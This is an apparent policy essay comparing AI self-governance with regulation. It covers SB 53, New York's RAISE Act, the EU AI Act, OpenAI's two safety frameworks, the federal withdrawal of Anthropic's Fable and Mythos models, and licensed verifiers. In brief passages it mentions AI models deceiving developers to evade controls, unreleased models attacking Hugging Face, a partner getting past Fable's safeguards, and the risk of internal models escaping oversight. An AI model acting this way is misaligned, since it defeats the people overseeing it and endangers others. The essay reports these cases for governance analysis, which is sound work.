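Scorecards mostly reward disclosure, so a company that publishes a frank account of a weak process may score better than one that keeps a good process private. A board may do best to use a scorecard as a list of questions. Directors could ask managers to explain every score of zero, and publish the answers that contain no confidential information.

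### Money, secrecy and outdated standards

An assessor that depends on a company's money has a reason to go easy on it. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering computing costs and providing equipment. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture also partners commercially with Anthropic to help businesses use Claude. Accenture knows a lot about how large organisations use AI, but it would have much more to lose from a damning report than METR would.

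Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. One possible model comes from environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more accurately, and the factories cut it. AI companies could similarly pay into a shared fund whose administrators chose the assessors, although far fewer people are qualified to assess a frontier model than to measure pollution.

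Secrecy is harder to remove because some of the evidence could help attackers or speed up rivals. The best compromise is probably to give the full report to a small group with the power to act on it, as OpenAI has agreed to do with its committee, and to publish the conclusions with a description of what was withheld. This works only if the committee has its own technical staff.

Standards also age quickly. ISO/IEC 42001 and the Partnership on AI's deployment guidance both date from 2023, before companies routinely let AI agents work on their own. For embedded assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI both say that no standards exist yet. A board that promises to follow one fixed edition of a standard may end up requiring the wrong tests, while a promise to follow every future edition lets an outside body change the company's duties without its consent. A sensible middle course is to treat the current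 edition as a minimum and review it every year and after every serious incident.

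## What law adds to self-governance

A board that adopts an outside standard can drop it when a competitor pulls ahead. A law binds the competitor too, and no single company can repeal it. California and the European Union already have laws on the most capable AI models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require companies to write safety rules, publish them and report serious incidents. Companies normally still decide whether to release a model, although EU officials can order a dangerous one off the market.

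The US government went further in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Anthropic had no chance to contest the order first, and the letter it received did not explain the danger in any detail.

### The case for law and the case against it

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023. Six months later, they argued in *AI Firms Mustn’t Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI’s Board* (2024) that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. OpenAI had seemed a promising place to try it because a nonprofit controlled the company. If OpenAI could not hold itself to its mission, they saw little reason to trust companies with weaker structures. They wanted governments to start building effective regulation.

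Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who had joined OpenAI's board after the dismissal, replied that an outside law firm's investigation had found that worries about product safety did not cause it. Their reply fairly corrects anyone who treats the episode as a fight over a dangerous model. But Toner and McCauley's argument mostly holds, because the directors had a clear legal power, used it, and could not make the decision last a week. A better objection is that one failure is weak evidence about every company. OpenAI's safety committee has since delayed at least two models.

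Toner has also called for outside auditors, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", and for a way to report incidents, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*. California now requires incident reports, but companies have brought in outside auditors mainly through voluntary deals.

Opponents of regulation say law is too slow for AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026. New York's legislature passed its AI bill in June 2025, but it takes effect eighteen months later.

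Legislators also know less about AI models than the companies do. California decides which developers to cover partly by how much computing power they used to train a model, a figure companies rarely publish. In January 2026, only two developers, OpenAI and xAI, were publicly known to be covered, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger, since two models trained with similar amounts can differ greatly in what they can do.

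A regulator can also be captured, meaning that it starts to serve an interest other than the public's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May 2026 that a regulatory choke point would inevitably become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. It preferred that companies voluntarily share new models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre, a few weeks before release. Toner and McCauley worried about capture by the leading AI companies, which might welcome rules that small competitors could not afford to follow.

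IAI's *We need to democratize AI* offers a third answer, arguing for corporate governance that better represents humanity because state regulation is slow and company-appointed directors are unaccountable. A more representative board might well make better decisions, but it would still govern only one company.

### Why one company's veto is not enough

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model that they could release now or hold back until a better safeguard is ready. The numbers below are invented payoffs for each outcome, with A's listed first.

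| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A releases now** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B waits, A gets 8 by waiting and 10 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 2 by waiting and 4 by releasing. A therefore gets 2 more by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both release and get 4 each, although they would have had 8 each if both had waited.

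Suppose a regulator charges a penalty, *p*, for releasing before the safeguard is ready. Releasing is then worth 10 − *p* if the other company waits and 4 − *p* if it also releases. Waiting is worth 8 and 2 in those cases, so it is better in both when *p* > 2. With a penalty of 3, A would get 7 by releasing alone and 8 by waiting with B, so it would rather wait. The same is true of B, so both wait and neither pays the penalty.

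The fine also deters companies only if they expect to pay it. If the regulator catches one early release in ten, the fine has to exceed 20 to have the same effect on a company that considers its chance of being caught.

If company A's safety committee blocks the release, company B will still release, because it gets 10 by releasing and 8 by waiting. A then gets 2, half of what it would have had without the committee. The public may still be safer with one hasty release than with two, but A's shareholders and employees have a reason to want a weaker committee.

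Real companies do not always face payoffs like these. A cautious company may win customers who need reliable products, and a hasty one could lose far more in a disaster than it gained. Anthropic paused its general releases of new advanced models in November 2026, although no law required it to. Penalties also work only on companies the regulator can reach, so a fine in California does little to restrain a foreign developer with no business there.

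### What three laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the EU's AI Act all cover the largest developers. The EU's Code of Practice explains how a company can meet its duties under the AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, on similar terms to California's | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
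| Internal governance | Publish a safety framework and describe who makes sure staff follow it | Publish a similar framework | Under the Code, assign oversight of risk to a named body and give it resources |
| Reporting incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Under the Code, within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects certain safety staff | No protection of its own | EU whistleblower law applies |
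| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and addresses these risks and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also describe the company's internal governance, but SB 53 sets no standard for the quality of that governance. A company could apparently comply by describing an advisory council with no budget or vote.

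California's incident-reporting rule is narrow. Most of the events listed in Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The main exception is when a model, outside testing, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that significantly increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it.

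Large developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, according to the National Law Review. This duty covers models before release, when outsiders usually know least about them. The public will not see the summaries, though, because the California Legislature exempted them and the incident reports from the state's public records law. The state will start publishing anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblowing in January 2027, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).

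Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53's whistleblower rule covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who happened to find a problem might not be covered. Covered employees can report a substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal regulator, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. A safety committee could learn from these reports about problems that managers had left out of their briefings.

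New York's law became much milder before it was final. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the largest fine to $3 million. Unlike California, New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them every year. Financial regulators are used to questioning companies that know more than they do, but the new office will need people who understand AI.

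The EU has the strongest powers of the three. Its AI Office can demand information and test models itself, and the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company does not need permission to launch a model, but one that has signed the Code must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest EU fine would be $600 million. Such a company could easily treat California's $1 million fine as a cost of doing business, unless the state found many violations.

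The Code also covers governance in more detail than either state law. Signatories assign oversight of severe risks to a body such as a board committee, make particular managers responsible for those risks, and have someone else check that the managers are doing their job. They should tell staff about the company's whistleblowing policy every year. They should also have independent outside evaluators assess a new model, unless it is as safe as one already assessed this way or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

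Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. The Code is only partly co-regulation, because companies and other outsiders contributed to the drafting, but independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the text.

President Trump has tried to override state laws on AI. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes an order that told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. A president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress or a court decides otherwise. The dispute still makes it harder for companies to predict which rules they will face in two years.

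### Two rulebooks at OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. It had used its voluntary Preparedness Framework since 2023. OpenAI (2026) said that the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain called the newer one watered down.

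| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| A model with critical capabilities | OpenAI stops further development until it has suitable safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
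| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice | Gives recommendations, with fewer defined tasks |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, where a model might get around oversight |
| Manipulating people on a large scale | Not one of the tracked risks | Covered, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |

The row on internal models matters most, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. SB 53 requires OpenAI to assess the risk that a model used internally will escape its control, but the legal framework leaves out other dangers of internal use that the voluntary framework covers.

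The legal framework is broader in that the EU Code names harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must consider. OpenAI's framework includes this risk, although the company had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025. OpenAI has promised little, preferring to watch for manipulation after release rather than test for it beforehand. But without the Code, OpenAI's framework would probably not cover manipulation at all.

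The wording about outside experts may also understate OpenAI's duties. For Europe, the document is only a public summary of a longer framework, and the Code's expectation of outside evaluation applies to OpenAI even if the summary omits it.

OpenAI has two different overseers because it has two legal audiences. It names the directors of its Irish subsidiary as the overseers of severe risks for EU purposes. It will show important changes to the legal framework both to them and to the Safety and Security Committee in San Francisco. OpenAI's lawyers run the process for updating the framework, which is sensible for a compliance document, but lawyers are trained to avoid promises that could later be used against a client.

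### Does liability make companies promise less?

SB 53 gives companies a reason to be cautious about what they promise. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* explains that each large developer writes its own plan for balancing the risks and benefits of its models. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its plan. A developer that promises ten weeks of outside testing and delivers eight could therefore be fined, even though one that promised and delivered only two would not be.

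In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity but, according to the group, had not put in place the safeguards against misbehaviour that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work alone for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Three months later, it published a separate framework for legal purposes.

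The order of events suggests that liability affected what OpenAI was willing to promise in a binding document, but it does not prove OpenAI's motive. OpenAI also needed a text that used the definitions in two laws. Anthropic also has a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Large companies in other industries often keep legal minimums separate from their more ambitious internal goals.

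OpenAI has not withdrawn its more demanding promises. It paused some of its work on Astra when the model approached a critical level, which is roughly what its voluntary framework calls for. But a company under pressure may abandon its voluntary rules and follow only the legal ones. SB 53 offers a little protection against this because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary framework could therefore face a penalty.

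Governments could reduce the problem by setting minimum content for frameworks, as the EU Code partly does. If every framework had to include outside testing of dangerous capabilities, a company would gain nothing by leaving it out. An early version of SB 53 took a step in this direction. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped this requirement. Audits would have made it much easier to catch developers that broke their protocols, though they would not have strengthened weak protocols.

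### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was remarkably good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Until then, the federal government had mostly left AI developers alone. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine powerful new models before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a classified test of hacking ability would determine which models the order covered. Participation was voluntary, and the order said it created no licensing requirement.

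Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

The two sides gave different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public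 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the government never published its evidence. If Sacks was right, Anthropic kept a dangerous product on sale after a warning, and none of its directors or trustees is known to have objected. If Anthropic was right, the government recalled a model available to hundreds of millions of people over a weakness that competing models also had.

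The government's legal authority was also uncertain. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But people who query Fable never receive its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a chatbot's answer counts as a release of the underlying technology, since the same rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service. The letter also cited a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, yet the letter applied to foreigners from all countries. Rozenshtein found the legal theory at least plausible, and thought Congress would have to write a proper framework if the government wanted to switch models on and off.

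The government and Anthropic reached a deal before any court decided the matter. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Anthropic made four commitments to the government, including wider access to its models before release, according to GovCon Wire.

On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, instead of launching it openly as planned. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said this should not become the normal way to release models. Compliance was voluntary, but in practice OpenAI waited for permission, and officials approved a broad launch in July.

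### Public power without published rules

The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but kept it secret. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published by the law and national security outlet Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had been allowed to read it. They also did not know whether a participating company could share its models with other governments. This last question affects safety directly because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests new models.

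The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in November the government still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Secrecy also helps large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big developers had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Start-ups cannot prepare for a review if they have not seen its rules. The advantage here came from the lack of public rules, whereas critics of regulation usually blame capture on detailed public rules that only rich companies can follow.

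Conner had made a longer case in August, in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But he worried about what a president could do with a secret power over releases. For example, a president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or hold up one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

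Conner's examples were hypothetical, but the government's quarrel with Anthropic makes them harder to dismiss. The Pentagon had been fighting the company in court for months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. People who disagree about much else shared the concern. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also concluded in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that a supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory approval. PYMNTS found in *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) that some people in the industry now missed the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

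The order did take a commercially important model off the market within hours, against the wishes of Anthropic's executives. No body inside the company is known to have attempted that. Public authorities can act this quickly when they have broad discretion. They are slower when they have to publish rules, hear objections and give reasons, but those steps protect companies from arbitrary treatment.

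A statute could keep most of the speed. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rasser stresses proportionate remedies. If a model's safeguards fail in one area, for instance, officials could require the company to disable that function while it repairs them, before they consider a complete shutdown. Members of Congress have introduced bills on these questions, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

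The administration could not have created a compulsory licensing system through the June order alone. Just Security argued that such a system would need either an existing law that allowed it or a new one from Congress.

### Licensed private verifiers

Some reformers want to combine the speed and knowledge of private experts with the authority of the state. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government would set the goals and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find the cheapest effective methods.

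California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was a voluntary version of the idea. The state would license private organisations to write AI safety standards and check whether developers met them. Developers could choose to seek certification, and in return an early version of the bill gave them a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by a certified model. The state could withdraw an organisation's licence if its standards were poor or it failed to enforce them.

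For the hypothetical model that broke into a simulated water utility in six of twenty attempts, a verifier might have set a limit of one success in twenty with all safeguards switched on. The company would submit the model and its new filter for testing. If the attack still worked three times, the company could launch without a certificate, but anyone harmed by an attack could point that out in court. The company's directors would also have to explain to shareholders why they had given up the protection.

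Such a reward can solve the two-company problem as well as a penalty can. Suppose certification is worth *r* to a company that waits for the safeguard. If the other company also waits, the payoff is 8 + *r* for waiting and 10 for not waiting. If the other company does not wait, the payoffs are 2 + *r* and 4. Waiting is the better choice in both cases when *r* is more than 2. But legal protection is worth that much only to a company that expects expensive lawsuits and thinks it could lose them. Courts have little experience with claims that an AI model caused a disaster, so companies may not value the defence highly.

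Critics of SB 813 had the opposite objection to the same defence. They feared that it would protect developers too much, and that people harmed by a certified model would struggle to get compensation. A certificate shows that a model met a standard on a particular day, while a lawsuit can reveal what the company knew and when. The state could reduce this risk by cancelling the protection if a developer had withheld evidence from its verifier.

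The other serious worry is competition between verifiers, because a developer that chooses and pays its own verifier will be tempted to pick an easy one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that paid them received top ratings for bonds that later collapsed. Licensing helps only if the state can tell a lenient verifier from a strict one, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to get from the verifiers. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, would remove most of the temptation.

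Supporters reply that the same problems are worse under the alternatives. Companies already choose their own assessors and can limit what those assessors see, and no public authority can take away an assessor's right to practise. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would certify auditors without government oversight. A state licence would at least give somebody outside the industry the power to intervene.

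SB 813 stalled in the state Senate in 2025 and appears to have lapsed when the legislature's two-year session ended in November 2026. Its supporters, including the nonprofit Fathom, would need a new bill to revive it in California. They would also need verifiers, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model competently, and several of them already work for the companies they would have to judge.

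A company with a licensed verifier would still need its own safety committee to decide when a model is ready to submit, whether staff may use it in the meantime, and what to do about a danger that the standard does not cover. The law could require the verifier to send its full findings to the committee and the state at the same time. Directors could then no longer say that management had kept a failed test from them, and the state would know what the directors had been told.
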